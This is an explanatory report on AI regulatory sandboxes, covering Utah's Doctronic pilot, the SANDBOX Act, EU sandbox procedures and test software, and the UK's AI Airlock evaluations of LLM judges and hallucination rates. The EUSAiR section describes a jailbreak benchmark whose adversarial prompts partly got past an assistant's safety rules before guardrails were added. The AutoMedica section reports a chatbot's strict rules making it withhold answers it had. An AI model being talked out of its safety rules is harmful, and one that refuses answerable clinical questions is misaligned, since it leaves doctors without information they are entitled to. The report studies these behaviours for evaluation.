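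The state refused to suspend the pilot. Officials replied in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a physician still reviewed every renewal. That is a good answer about patient safety in the first stage, but it doesn't address the American College of Physicians' concern about what the first stage can prove about the later ones.

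The pilot could also have tested an evaluation method with almost no extra work. Doctronic's protocol calls for an LLM judge to review every patient interaction. While physicians are also reviewing every case, the office could compare their reviews with the judge's to see which errors the judge misses. Once the physicians see only 5–10% of cases, the judge will be the only reviewer of the rest. The required monthly figures don't include this comparison, but the agreement lets the office ask for any other relevant information.

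### The SANDBOX Act

The federal government has less experience with waivers. *Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Sandboxes* (Nabil, 2024) describes two sandbox programmes that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau created in 2019. The bureau let one of them expire in 2022. Nabil also found that many US sandboxes had struggled to attract a steady flow of applicants and to turn their findings into wider reform.

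In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended that federal agencies set up sandboxes or "AI Centers of Excellence", where companies would test AI tools quickly while committing to "open sharing of data and results", as quoted by the Future of Privacy Forum.

Two months later, Senator Ted Cruz introduced the *SANDBOX Act* (2025) in the US Senate. The bill would let a company ask for relief from almost any federal regulation that stands in the way of an AI product. Applicants would have to fall under US jurisdiction and have a business in the country, or plan to set one up soon after signing an agreement. They would apply to the Director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, who would forward each application to the agency responsible for the rule.

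The agency would have 90 days to decide, with one possible extension of 30 days. If it missed the deadline, the Director would presume it had no objection. If it refused, the company could appeal to the Director, who could overrule the agency. A waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it four times, for a maximum of ten years. The programme would end after 12 years.

In June 2026, PolicySoup's *S. 2750 (119th) Bill Overview* still listed the bill in the Senate Commerce Committee, where it had been since its introduction. A similar dispute has begun over financial regulation. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Coalition Urges Senate Not to Let Companies Waive Financial Regulations for AI* describes a September 2026 letter opposing "AI Innovation Labs" in another bill, the CLARITY Act.

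Senator Cruz argues that a sandbox would give entrepreneurs "room to breathe, to build, to compete" within guardrails, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. He has also described the bill as consistent with the AI Action Plan, Tech Policy Press reports. An article in Lawfare, a legal publication, disputes the charge that the bill would leave consumers exposed. The programme couldn't waive federal statutes, rescind state laws or remove consumers' right to sue, and a company would remain criminally liable for offences its waiver didn't cover.

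The bill's text mostly supports these points. Companies would have to sign an agreement on reducing risks, warn consumers that the product is under test and report harmful incidents within 72 hours. But the bill protects only lawsuits in which consumers seek actual damages or an equitable remedy, such as a court order. And although its waivers don't cover statutes, they can cover regulations that a statute expressly required an agency to adopt. Congress often relies on such regulations to give a statute its practical effect.

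The bill fits the AI Action Plan less well. Participants would report to the Director, who would pass programme materials to Congress, but the bill doesn't require them to share data openly. It also states that they need not publish proprietary information.

*The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*, published in September 2026 by the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, calls the bill an "unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation". The bill's text is broad. It covers any "business model or production method" that uses AI even in part, so a factory that schedules its production line with AI could apply. The Director could also propose a waiver without a company asking for one, and anyone could apply to use it once it was granted, which would make it look more like a suspension of the rule than a test.

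The think tank's title also overstates the case by calling this deregulation "unfettered". Agencies would review applications, companies would need written agreements, and only Congress could repeal a rule permanently, although the bill would speed up the vote.

Both sides pay less attention to how to measure safety. Each year the Director would recommend amending or repealing rules because companies had operated safely without them. The bill doesn't define safe operation, or specify how many cases that judgement needs or who should check them. Companies would identify risks and incidents themselves, in three reports over a two-year waiver. A small trial with no reported incidents could therefore be used to argue for repealing a rule, even though it would be weak evidence that the error rate was low.

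Utah's arrangement is better in two respects. The agency that knows the rule has to agree, so a missed deadline can't count as consent. The office can also end a test for any reason, while the SANDBOX Act allows a waiver to be revoked only when a company breaks its agreement and doesn't fix the breach in the time allowed, which must be at least 30 days. If a product turned out to be dangerous even though the company had kept to its agreement, the Director would need some other power to stop it, perhaps one written into the agreement.

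### The UK's AI Growth Lab

The UK government proposed its own waiver scheme, the AI Growth Lab, in October 2025. The authorities would temporarily relax particular rules so that companies could test AI products under supervision in fields such as healthcare, transport and professional services. The government asked for evidence on whether a central body or the individual regulators should run it.

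A central body could try the same LLM judge on a medical chatbot and a legal one and see whether it fails in the same way on both. A medical regulator would know better which failures harm patients. Utah gets some of both advantages by having a central office and the responsible agency sign each agreement.

### What a waiver can teach, and what it costs

A company can count its system's errors without a waiver by running the system alongside physicians who make the actual decisions and comparing its answers with theirs. Doctronic's first stage is close to this, since a physician must approve every renewal before it goes out. An authority that could only give guidance could have obtained much the same 91% figure.

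The waiver matters once the system acts without physician review. Evaluators can then compare its scores from the review period with what later happens to patients. If physicians approved 97% of renewals but patients were later harmed at an unexpectedly high rate, the agreement rate was a poor measure of safety. Patients may also behave differently when they know no doctor will read their answers.

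Doctronic's second stage could also show how many errors the reviewers miss, because pharmacists receive renewals that no physician has yet checked, and physicians review the same renewals later. If pharmacists flag 10 real errors and physicians flag 20, with five on both lists, then the physicians caught half of the pharmacists' errors. This suggests that physicians catch about half of all errors, and that the true total is nearer 40 than the 25 the two groups found. The estimate works only if the two groups check independently and are about equally likely to notice any given error, which is doubtful, since pharmacists are probably better at spotting drug interactions. Even a rough figure would be better than assuming that physicians catch everything. This comparison isn't possible in the first stage, because the physicians have already removed the errors they noticed.

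Gaining this knowledge puts patients at risk. If the serious error rate is 1%, about ten of the 1,000 patients in Doctronic's second stage will receive a harmful or unsuitable renewal before any physician looks at it. Their right to sue offers some protection, but only after an injury, and it may be hard to use. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability when a prescribing error injures someone.

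A waiver is therefore easiest to justify when supervised tests have shown that the error rate is low and only unsupervised use can answer the remaining question. After 250 cases without an error in a group of medicines, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is still about 1.2%. The office could keep physicians reviewing decisions for 3,000 cases, which would lower that bound to 0.1% if they found no errors. This would take longer and cost Doctronic more in physicians' time, but it would expose no extra patients to unreviewed decisions.

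## How a sandbox test is planned, run and recorded

Doctronic's physicians agreed with 91% of its system's renewals, or 97% under a more generous counting rule. To interpret such a figure, a regulator needs to know who chose the test, who ran it and how they counted, and all of this should preferably be settled before the results come in. The EU's AI Act leaves most of these questions to the sandbox plan. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller procedure, which divides an engagement into 29 activities and assigns responsibility for each. The researchers, from the Luxembourg Institute of Science and Technology (LIST) and the University of Luxembourg, based the procedure on their own reading of the Act and haven't yet checked it against real engagements.

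### From application to sandbox plan

Of the 29 activities, 24 cover a company's progress through the sandbox. The other five connect the sandbox to outside resources such as EU computing centres and test facilities.

The company behind the medical chatbot would start with the competent authority's helpdesk, which offers informal advice and a questionnaire to work out the system's risk category. A company with a minimal-risk system continues to use the helpdesk, and one with a limited-risk system can apply for legal guidance. A company with a high-risk system should normally apply for technical testing as well. If the system involves a prohibited practice, the company has to stop or change it.

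The application describes the chatbot's purpose, its users, its possible effects on fundamental rights and its existing safeguards. When choosing between applicants, the authority considers whether they can document and share what they learn. This criterion is sensible for testing evaluation methods, because if a company keeps poor records, it can pass a test without anyone learning whether the test was good.

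In the preparation stage that follows, the authority checks that the chatbot's stated purpose still fits its risk category, reviews the sandbox plan and appoints specialists, called technical testers, to run the tests. The company documents the chatbot's architecture, data flows and limits, and the testers check this documentation.

In this order, the authority reviews the plan before it appoints the testers and well before anyone sets test objectives, so the first version of the plan may not name any tests. The parties could add tests later. The European Commission's draft rules allowed changes to a plan during the engagement if the company and the authority both agreed.

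### Controls and tests

Buscemi and colleagues distinguish between controls and tests. A control is a safeguard or working practice the provider should have in place, such as a risk management procedure or a system for tracking versions of a dataset. For the chatbot, one control is a rule that a clinician must review every complaint. The authority inspects controls by reading documents and examining processes. Technical testers run tests, which measure how the system or its data behave, for example by counting the emergencies the chatbot mishandles.

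Six of the 29 activities deal with controls. The authority works out which safeguards the system needs, translates them into specific types of control and links those to standards or guidelines. It then inspects what the company has done, suggests improvements and keeps a shared record of progress.

Reviewing a company's controls doesn't require running its chatbot. A company could have an excellent written procedure for testing emergencies and still have a chatbot that under-triages half of them. But tests depend on controls too. If the company doesn't track its chatbot's versions, the authority may learn little from a good result in March about the version on sale in June.

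In the paper's terms, a "Core" sandbox covers only controls and legal guidance, and an "Extended" sandbox adds technical testing. The law doesn't make this distinction. It matters in practice because an authority can run a Core sandbox alone but needs technical testers for an Extended one.

The paper illustrates the Core route with an invented start-up that sells emotion recognition software for customer service and recruitment. The system is high-risk, but the company has already tested it internally and asks only for guidance. The authority spends three months answering questions and reviewing controls, then approves a six-month live pilot. This fits poorly with the paper's advice that high-risk systems should normally get technical testing, since nobody outside the company repeats its tests before real people encounter the product.

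According to the paper, authorities may rely on a company's earlier results if those results were produced with the same methodology. An authority could make this safer by having a technical tester rerun a random sample of the company's tests.

### The six stages of testing

Technical testing has six stages, which the paper takes from a method developed at RISE, Sweden's state research institutes. The last column applies each stage to the chatbot.

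| Stage | Who does it | For the medical chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Set objectives | Provider and testers | Find out how often it under-triages emergencies |
| Match objectives to types of test | Testers, coordinated by the authority | Choose an accuracy test, plus a robustness test with reworded cases |
| Link tests to published methods | Testers | Choose the cases, answer format and scoring procedure |
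| Build the environment | Testers, or the provider with their guidance | Connect the chatbot, the cases and an LLM judge |
| Run the tests | Testers, or the provider with their guidance | Put the cases to a fixed version and save every answer |
| Report | Testers and provider | Write up the results for review with the authority |

The third stage largely determines the evaluation method. The triage replication by Fraile Navarro and colleagues showed that such choices can greatly change the measured error rate. According to the paper, testers should rely on standards, high-quality scientific literature or best practice. Few standards are finished, so testers will often have to use the literature, where many benchmarks are published without evidence of validity.

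None of the six stages checks the evaluation method itself, but an authority could add such a check without much extra work. Testers would choose two answer formats at the third stage and run both on the same version of the chatbot at the fifth. Before anyone wrote the report, doctors would score a sample of the answers without seeing the LLM judge's scores. The authority would then learn how much the format affects the result and which answers the judge scores wrongly.

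In the paper's second invented case, a company tests a camera system that warns of dangerous behaviour at road junctions. The system goes through three rounds of testing in six months. The version matters because the participants refine both the system and the evaluation framework after each round. In the eighth month, they run a large-scale simulation on a national computing facility.

If the product and the test change together, testers can't tell from the scores alone which one made the difference. Suppose the chatbot under-triages 20% of emergencies in the first round. The company then retrains it, the testers rewrite the cases, and the figure falls to 10%. To find out why, the testers can run the old chatbot on the new cases. If it under-triages 12% of them, the new cases account for eight of the ten percentage points and the retraining for two.

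This comparison requires the old version of the chatbot and the exact settings of the first test. Under the proposal, each engagement would have an explicit, versioned specification, which would preserve the settings, but the company would still have to keep the old chatbot.

### What the test software has to do

Tests like these need a good deal of software, and existing tools produce results in different formats. *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues, 2026) sets out 11 requirements for a sandbox's test infrastructure and describes open-source software designed to meet them. The requirements come from the AI Act, consultations with authorities and EU initiatives, and the researchers' experience as testers.

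The paper compares the Configurator with several existing tools. COMPL-AI, a test suite based on the AI Act, has a fixed set of 27 benchmarks for language models only. Singapore's AI Verify is closer in purpose to the Configurator, but it has no documented way to combine results from arbitrary outside tools. The authors did the ratings themselves, including those for their own software.

Three of the requirements concern the choice of tests. The infrastructure must adapt to each system, work with outside tools and accept new tests as plug-ins. The Configurator's catalogue has ten plug-ins so far, which test the safety and robustness of LLMs and the performance of more conventional machine learning models.

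A developer who adds a plug-in has to make it run in the framework, convert its output to a common format, supply report templates and document it. A scientific reference is optional, so a test can meet all the conditions without any evidence that it is valid. The team plans a "verified" tier with checks on security and documentation, but hasn't decided whether a competent authority should also endorse a test's claimed link to particular legal requirements.

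The software must also store the output of every test and control in a shared data model, together with details of the system, dataset, settings and relevant law. It must give lawyers, developers and officials different dashboards based on the same data, and generate reports with sections for different readers.

A common format can also make results look comparable when they aren't. Results from letter answers and from prose answers could both appear in the database as "under-triage rate", so the recorded settings have to include the answer format. The authors hope that a common format will eventually help the AI Office aggregate findings from many sandboxes. They attribute that task to Article 58(2)(i), but the text of that provision on artificialintelligenceact.eu doesn't mention the AI Office.

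Three more requirements protect information. Each party needs its own access rights, because the provider shouldn't read the authority's internal deliberations and the authority may not be entitled to see proprietary details of the model. The software must be able to run inside the provider's systems, since companies in fields such as healthcare and finance often can't let their data leave. It also needs strong security, because it holds evidence of a system's weaknesses.

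The remaining two help outsiders to check the process. One is open-source code, which lets an authority inspect the software. The other is a log that reveals tampering. The Configurator's log relies on hashes, short fingerprints that a function H computes from data. Any change to the data changes its hash. With four test results, the software first hashes each result to get h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄, then combines them in pairs:

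h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂)

h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄)

root = H(h₁₂, h₃₄)

If someone later alters the first result, h₁ changes, and so do h₁₂ and the root. Anyone with a copy of the original root can detect the change. With this structure, known as a Merkle tree, checking that one entry belongs to a log of 1,024 takes only ten other hashes.

The log can't reveal that a result was false when it was entered, or that someone ran a test elsewhere and never logged it. It also can't reveal altered results if the person who altered them can replace the only copy of the root hash. The reliability of the log, the storage and the security depends partly on where the software runs. When the data can't leave the provider, the software runs on machines controlled by the company under assessment. The authority should therefore receive the root hash regularly during testing and keep its own copies.

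### The EUSAiR pilot

The team used part of the Configurator in a EUSAiR pilot. EUSAiR, a project supported by the Commission's AI Office, ran trial sandboxes from October 2025 to April 2026. The participant was an Italian start-up with an LLM-based assistant for writing data protection impact assessments, which EU law requires before certain risky uses of personal data. The assistant holds a structured conversation with the user in English, French or Italian.

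The EUSAiR consortium took the role of the competent authority and provided legal experts. The start-up sent a product manager and a developer, and LIST supplied the technical tester.

The tester used two tests. StrongReject, a public benchmark from the Configurator's catalogue, checks whether adversarial prompts can make a system ignore its safety rules. The team wrote the second test for the pilot to measure how well the assistant completed assessments in different languages and with different underlying models.

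In the first StrongReject run, a "non-trivial proportion" of the attacks succeeded. The product manager and developer added guardrails, and the assistant resisted the attacks better in a later run. The legal experts then considered the remaining risk. The Configurator's report included their interpretation and the results, and EUSAiR attached that report to its official exit report.

So the start-up learned of a weakness and reduced it during the engagement. The size of the reduction is unclear because the paper gives neither success rates nor the number of attacks. The paper also gives no results for the purpose-built test.

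The missing numbers matter. Suppose 30 of 200 attacks succeeded in the first run and 18 of 200 in the second, a fall from 15% to 9%. If the two runs are independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for the improvement is about zero to 12 percentage points. Testers who used the same 200 attacks both times could estimate the improvement more precisely by comparing the outcomes attack by attack.

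If testers reuse the same attacks, however, developers may build guardrails that stop those attacks but do little against new ones. The same can happen with a public benchmark, which anyone can read. Testers can guard against this by holding back some attacks until the retest. They should also rerun the ordinary performance test, because guardrails can make an assistant refuse legitimate questions. The paper doesn't report whether the team did either.

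The paper also labels the test confusingly, describing StrongReject as a test of prompt injection and its result as better "jailbreak resistance". The terms overlap, but a jailbreak usually means a user's attempt to talk a model out of its rules, while prompt injection often refers to instructions hidden in material the model processes, such as a document. The article that introduced StrongReject has "jailbreaks" in its title. A regulator who read in an exit report that the assistant now resisted prompt injection might wrongly assume that someone had tested it with malicious documents.

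The pilot also left much of the Configurator untried:

| Part of the Configurator | What it does | Used in the pilot? |
|---|---|---|
| Qualification step | Turns a questionnaire into a profile of the AI system | No |
| Test engine | Runs the tests and keeps their settings | No, the team ran both tests outside it and imported the results |
| Shared data model | Stores all results in one structure | Yes |
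| Dashboard | Displays results and collects comments | Yes |
| Report generator | Produces reports for different readers | Yes |
| Tamper-evident log | Reveals later changes to logged entries | No |

The qualification step probably needs the most scrutiny. An LLM writes the system's profile from the completed questionnaire, and the profile guides the choice of tests. During development, the team saw the LLM put systems in the wrong sector and omit groups of people the systems affect. Users can correct the profile, but nobody has systematically evaluated this step, and the team hasn't measured how often users would need to make corrections.

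Apart from the new test and its report template, the parts the team used worked without modification. This is decent evidence that these parts can handle results from an outside tool. But the people who built the software also ran the tests and wrote the account, so a pilot by a different team would be more convincing. Technical, legal and domain experts also interpreted the same results differently, which shows a limit of any shared database.

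### How a provider can leave tests out

The provider being assessed usually has a say in its own tests. In the 2025 procedure, the provider and the testers set the objectives, and the authority has no listed responsibility at that stage. With the Configurator, the technical tester consults the provider when selecting tests. Buscemi and colleagues recognise this conflict of interest, since a provider can make an assessment look favourable by leaving tests out, without misreporting anything.

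Suppose the chatbot would pass eight of ten tests and fail the two in which the patient is a child. The company persuades the tester to drop those two because children are outside the chatbot's intended use, and the report shows eight passes out of eight. Parents will still ask the chatbot about their children, even if the company is right about the intended use.

A provider can also find out beforehand which tests to avoid. The Configurator is open source, and companies are encouraged to use it for self-assessment. This helps with product development, but it also lets a company try the tests in private and then argue against the ones it failed.

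The Configurator's main safeguard is to record the selection of tests in the audit trail and repeat it in the report, so that the authority can see what the tester left out. The authority can notice that a tester skipped one of the ten plug-ins in the catalogue, but the record won't reveal a gap where nobody has written a test. None of the ten plug-ins is for medical triage, for example.

A list of selected tests can also omit choices made within a test. If a company argues for letter answers instead of prose in an emergency triage test, the measured error rate may fall by more than half, but the list entry would be the same. The report would need to give the answer format and explain why the tester chose it.

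The paper also says that the authority can require a minimum set of tests. This is a stronger safeguard because the provider can't negotiate those tests away. But the authority has to know which tests to require, and the first of the 11 requirements is based on the idea that nobody can prescribe suitable metrics and thresholds in advance for every system. A minimum set general enough for both a medical chatbot and a traffic camera will miss the dangers specific to each. For the chatbot, the authority could ask emergency physicians which cases to add.

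The sandbox plan could also name the tests, answer formats and pass marks before the first official run. Under the Commission's draft, a company would have needed the authority's agreement to change the plan, so it couldn't have dropped a test on its own after a bad result. It could still have rehearsed the tests privately. Buscemi and colleagues leave open whether the provider, the tester or the authority should have the final say over which tests are selected.

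### What goes into the exit documents

When an engagement ends, the authority evaluates it against the objectives in the plan. The European Commission's draft required a written proof and an exit report at this stage. The written proof covered the activities "successfully carried out", the legal requirements examined and whether the project was completed. The exit report, due within two months, added the main regulatory issues and how the participants resolved them, any serious incidents, lessons learned, and tools or benchmarks that others could reuse.

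Neither document had to list the tests that participants considered and dropped. The word "successfully" might also lead an authority to omit a test that didn't work. Yet if an LLM judge repeatedly misread conditional medical advice, the next authority considering that judge would want to know. The draft allowed such a result to be reported under "lessons learned", and it separately required the authority to keep secure records of the sandbox activities.

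A template could make recording such details routine. According to the final recitals reproduced by Europalov, authorities should use available templates from the European Artificial Intelligence Board, where member states coordinate their work on the Act, and depart from them only when strictly necessary. Adding a field for tests considered but not run could therefore lead sandboxes across the EU to record them. The appliedAI Institute, a German research organisation, wants a mandatory EU template for exit reports and wants authorities to admit only applicants who consent to the publication of key findings.

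Under the 2024 version of Article 57(8) on ai-act-law.eu, an exit report can become public only if the provider and the authority both explicitly agree. The Commission's draft would have let the authority publish non-confidential key findings without that agreement. It also presumed that information could be disclosed unless the plan marked it as confidential, so a company would have had to think about publication before its first test.

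Germany has simulated the whole process. ZEVEDI (2026), a German research centre on digitalisation, reports that the simulation clarified what companies expect from a sandbox and which services it should offer. In *Trilateral pilot project for AI regulatory sandbox simulation successfully concluded* (2026), Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator that took part, says the two use cases were medical AI systems. It predicts that the exit report and written proof will help participants with their technical documentation and may significantly speed up conformity assessment. A simulation can't confirm that prediction, because the outcome depends on how the bodies that assess real products use the documents.

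Under the 2025 procedure, the authority shares non-confidential findings with other authorities and the AI Office after the exit report, and monitors the system once it is on the market. As with Doctronic's renewals, patients' later outcomes can reveal that a test was poor, but the authority would first have to check whether the chatbot or its users had changed since the sandbox.

The Commission's draft made this kind of follow-up voluntary. A company has little reason to volunteer data that might show its product performing worse than it did in the sandbox, so the authority would do better to ask the company, before admitting it, to commit to sharing that data.

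## Methods tested before release: AI judges, hallucination rates and explanations

The UK's AI Airlock has published far more figures than the EUSAiR pilot, which did not publish its attack success rates. Three of the Airlock's four pilot projects tested ways of evaluating a system before release: an LLM judge, a count of hallucinations, and tools for explaining a model's output. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK's medical device regulator, announced the Airlock in May 2024 to find out where its existing rules fit AI badly. The companies ran the tests themselves, and MHRA staff never had access to the test data.

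### Three test settings

The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) describes three test settings. In a simulation, clinicians, regulators, engineers and lawyers discuss a narrow question in a workshop, and no software has to run. In the virtual setting, the company runs its product on real or synthetic data in its own technical sandbox. In the real-world setting, the product runs in a hospital or alongside clinicians, but nobody uses its output to treat patients.

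For the medical chatbot, testers running a simulation might ask emergency physicians which wrong answers are dangerous. In a virtual test, they would give the chatbot a few hundred written descriptions of emergencies. In a real-world test, triage nurses could make their own decisions first and then compare them with the chatbot's advice.

The term "real-world testing" can mislead, because MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) defines it as work with retrospective or synthetic data. A "real-world" result from that phase may therefore not involve any live patients.

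The MHRA received about 40 applications for the pilot over two weeks in autumn 2024, and two reviewers assessed each one independently. Applicants needed an innovative product that could benefit patients, was ready for testing and raised a regulatory problem. Most also had to bring their own data and test environment. The MHRA shortlisted nine applicants and chose five, one of which dropped out when it became insolvent. Philips, AutoMedica, OncoFlow and Newton's Tree finished the pilot. Newton's Tree monitored AI systems that read chest X-rays.

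The second phase, in 2025–26, drew 51 applications for seven places. Three of the seven companies and public bodies tested products in several settings, and the other four took part only in workshops. Applications for a third phase opened in October 2026. That phase will focus on devices already in use, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026).

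Choosing products for the regulatory problems they raise makes sense when the aim is to test evaluation methods. But applicants that already have data and a test environment are better prepared than most, so a method that works for them may be harder for other companies to use.

### Philips: an AI judge for radiology reports

Philips is developing AutoImpression, an LLM feature that reads the findings in a radiology report and writes the "impression", a short summary of what matters. To test it, Philips needed many reports, including ones with unusual abnormalities, so it had an LLM write 4,000 synthetic ones. Each was modelled on a real report from MIMIC-IV, a public database of anonymised records from a US hospital. The LLM kept the structure of the original report and changed the findings.

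Philips therefore had two methods to check: the measures it used to decide whether the synthetic reports were good enough, and the LLM judge that scored the impressions.

One measure used BioBERT, a language model trained on biomedical text, to convert each report into a list of numbers. Software then calculated how similar two lists were, with 1 meaning almost identical. Most synthetic reports scored between 0.6 and 0.8 against their originals. Philips wanted reports that were realistic but different from the originals, and it took these scores as a sign that it had them.

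Two radiologists rated the similarity of 20 pairs of reports to test whether such measures matched expert opinion. Their average ratings correlated at 0.39 with BioBERT's scores, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.06 to 0.71, so the true relationship could be strong or absent. Of the seven correlations of this kind that Philips tested, two were statistically significant, but the chance of at least one false positive in seven independent tests is about 30%.

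The radiologists' scores were also a weak benchmark for the measures, because they did not correlate significantly with each other except on one question, how professional the language of the real reports was, where the correlation was negative (−0.52). MHRA suggests that the sample was too small or that the radiologists needed more training in using the scale.

The second check concerned the LLM judge. It scored each impression from 0 to 10 on four qualities:

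- accuracy: the facts are right
- clarity: the text is easy to understand
- groundedness: the findings support everything in the impression
- completeness: the impression includes everything important

The two radiologists then went through 70 pairs of reports and impressions and recorded whether they agreed with each of the judge's scores.

| Quality | First radiologist agreed | Second radiologist agreed | Combined |
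|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 52 of 70 | 53 of 70 | 75% |
| Clarity | 63 of 70 | 54 of 70 | 84% |
| Groundedness | 53 of 70 | 56 of 70 | 78% |
| Completeness | 46 of 70 | 45 of 70 | 65% |

Each combined figure comes from 140 ratings, but every pair appears twice, so the effective sample is smaller. If it is closer to 70, the 75% figure for accuracy has a 95% margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

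It's also unclear what the radiologists reviewed. MHRA describes a sample of 35 impressions, all for real reports, but gives results for 70 pairs. If all the impressions were for real reports, the check didn't test how well the judge handles impressions of synthetic reports.

### Two faults in the judge

The radiologists' comments are more useful than the percentages, because they show what the judge got wrong.

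The AI judge tended to confuse groundedness with completeness. Suppose the findings mention fluid around the lung and a small nodule, but the impression mentions only the fluid. A radiologist would call this impression incomplete but fully grounded, because it makes nothing up. The judge tended to lower its groundedness score too.

The groundedness score is meant to detect hallucinations. If omissions lower the score too, a developer who sees a poor score can't tell whether the system is inventing findings or leaving them out. The fixes may conflict, since strict rules against inventing findings can make a system leave out more.

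The judge also gave higher scores to impressions that contained recommendations, whether or not they were appropriate. Some impressions recommended surgery, which the radiologists thought a radiologist would not normally suggest. If Philips adjusted AutoImpression to score well with this judge, the product would probably make more recommendations of this kind.

Better definitions in the judge's instructions might fix the first fault. To check for the second, testers could write pairs of impressions that differ only in one inappropriate recommendation and see which the judge prefers.

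### When the experts disagree

The radiologists also scored the impressions themselves from 0 to 10. MHRA compared their scores using weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and counts large disagreements more than small ones. The two radiologists' agreement was only "fair", which on the usual scale means a kappa of roughly 0.2 to 0.4, where 1 is perfect.

One radiologist rejected 24 of the AI judge's 70 completeness scores, and the other rejected 25. If they rejected nearly the same scores, the judge was probably wrong about a third of the time. If they rejected entirely different ones, they disagreed with each other on 49 of the 70 scores. The judge could not have agreed with both radiologists on those 49, and it may have been no worse than either of them. The published totals fit both explanations, but a table showing how often both radiologists rejected the same score would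 help settle which is right. Philips must already have the data for it.

Another problem is that the judge gave mostly high scores, often a 9. If 80% of the impressions deserve a 9, a judge that gave every impression a 9 without reading it would be right 80% of the time. Testers have to include bad impressions to find out whether a judge can recognise them.

Philips prepared such a test from 20 real and 20 synthetic reports. It put five kinds of error into each, such as swapping left and right, naming the wrong organ or reversing a negative finding. In other copies it made harmless edits, which a good judge should ignore. This was the best-designed part of the project, but MHRA doesn't report how often the judge caught the errors or wrongly flagged the harmless edits. It says only that the judge needs to get better at identifying clinically significant errors.

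MHRA also warns that an LLM checking another LLM may share its blind spots and approve its mistakes. It adds that the LLM used, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had been trained on MIMIC-IV, so the test material wasn't new to the model. In the explainability workshop, reported in MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, one participant asked how anyone would know which of two disagreeing AI models was right, and what would happen if both were wrong.

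The second phase supported this caution. NHS England tested a tool that summarises patients' records at hospital discharge, and MHRA concluded that an LLM judge wasn't enough on its own to assure the quality of the summaries. Clinicians still had to calibrate the automated scores.

### AutoMedica: counting hallucinations

AutoMedica's product, SmartGuideline, answers doctors' questions about clinical guidelines. It uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a library of approved texts and an LLM writes an answer based on the retrieved passages. The library contains guidance from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England, and part of the British National Formulary, a standard reference on medicines.

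AutoMedica compared SmartGuideline with GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. Doctors used one of the two systems, without knowing which, to answer questions drawn from NICE guidance or the formulary. Human reviewers then checked every response. The company ran this test with an early version of SmartGuideline and again with an improved one.

| System | Answers | Hallucinations | Omissions |
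|---|---|---|---|
| SmartGuideline, early version | 413 | 0 | 35 (8.5%) |
| GPT-4o, compared with early version | 80 | 6 (7.5%) | 0 |
| SmartGuideline, improved version | 436 | 0 | 5 (1.1%) |
| GPT-4o, compared with improved version | 436 | 23 (5.3%) | 3 (0.7%) |

In its account of the hallucination workshop, MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* gives different figures for the early version, with 35 omissions in 333 tests (10.5%). MHRA doesn't explain the difference.

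SmartGuideline produced no hallucinations in 436 answers. By the 3/n rule, the 95% upper bound on its hallucination rate is about 0.7%, so it could still produce about 70 hallucinations in 10,000 answers. This is a good result for a small trial, but it doesn't show that RAG eliminates hallucinations. OncoFlow, which also used RAG, reported a hallucination rate of 3.4%, though it tested a different task and may have counted hallucinations differently.

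The bound would double to about 1.4% if AutoMedica's reviewers caught only half of the hallucinations, and workshop participants warned that even experienced reviewers can miss them.

The result also applies only to questions like those in the test. The test questions came from the same sources as SmartGuideline's library, so an approved answer nearly always existed. A doctor might ask about a patient with three conditions whose recommended treatments conflict. No single guideline may cover that case, and an LLM may be more likely to make up an answer.

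### What counts as a hallucination

GPT-4o's hallucination figure depends heavily on what counts as a hallucination. AutoMedica sorted the 23 hallucinated answers by type, and some belonged to more than one. Twelve contained "faithfulness" hallucinations, which are correct information that didn't match the source. Eight cited the wrong guideline. Only seven contained factual errors.

If only factual errors count, GPT-4o's rate falls from 5.3% to 1.6%. SmartGuideline still does better. If the two systems were equally prone to factual errors, the chance of one system making all seven would be only 1 in 64. But SmartGuideline's advantage shrinks to less than a third of the headline figure.

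The other types are worth counting because a doctor who follows a false citation wastes time, and a system that ignores its approved sources may get the next answer wrong. But every reviewer has to use the same definition, and MHRA's publications give several. In one place, a faithfulness hallucination is correct information that doesn't match the source. In another, it is broadly correct information with a citation to a source that doesn't exist. The workshop used the term for accurate information outside the system's intended scope or training data. Reviewers using these three definitions could easily report different rates for the same answers.

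### The trade-off with omissions

A system that refuses every question never hallucinates, so a hallucination rate means little without the rate of refusals. AutoMedica counted an omission when a system gave no answer or claimed to lack information that it had.

The early version of SmartGuideline failed to answer 8.5% of questions, partly because its strict safety rules made it sensitive to wording. GPT-4o answered every question but hallucinated in 7.5% of cases. If the two kinds of failure count equally, the systems did about equally well.

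The improved version did better. The combined rate of omissions and hallucinations was 1.1% for SmartGuideline and 6% for GPT-4o. AutoMedica had reduced omissions with no observed increase in hallucinations, so reducing one doesn't have to increase the other. SmartGuideline was still somewhat sensitive to wording. It could list the signs that a patient with a venous leg ulcer needs a referral, but gave no answer when a doctor asked for the "referral criteria".

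AutoMedica then rated the risks using ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices. It multiplied a score for likelihood by a score for severity. GPT-4o got 3 for each, which gave a rating of 9, or high risk. SmartGuideline's omissions got 2 for likelihood and 1 for severity, which gave a rating of 2, or low risk. AutoMedica reasoned that a doctor who receives no information can't base a decision on it, so there is no clinical risk.

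That is partly right, because a doctor who sees a refusal knows to look elsewhere, while a false answer may go unnoticed. But workshop participants argued that missing information can do as much harm as a hallucination, particularly when the clinician doesn't know it is missing. A doctor told there isn't enough information might conclude that no guidance exists. In an emergency, searching for another source also takes time.

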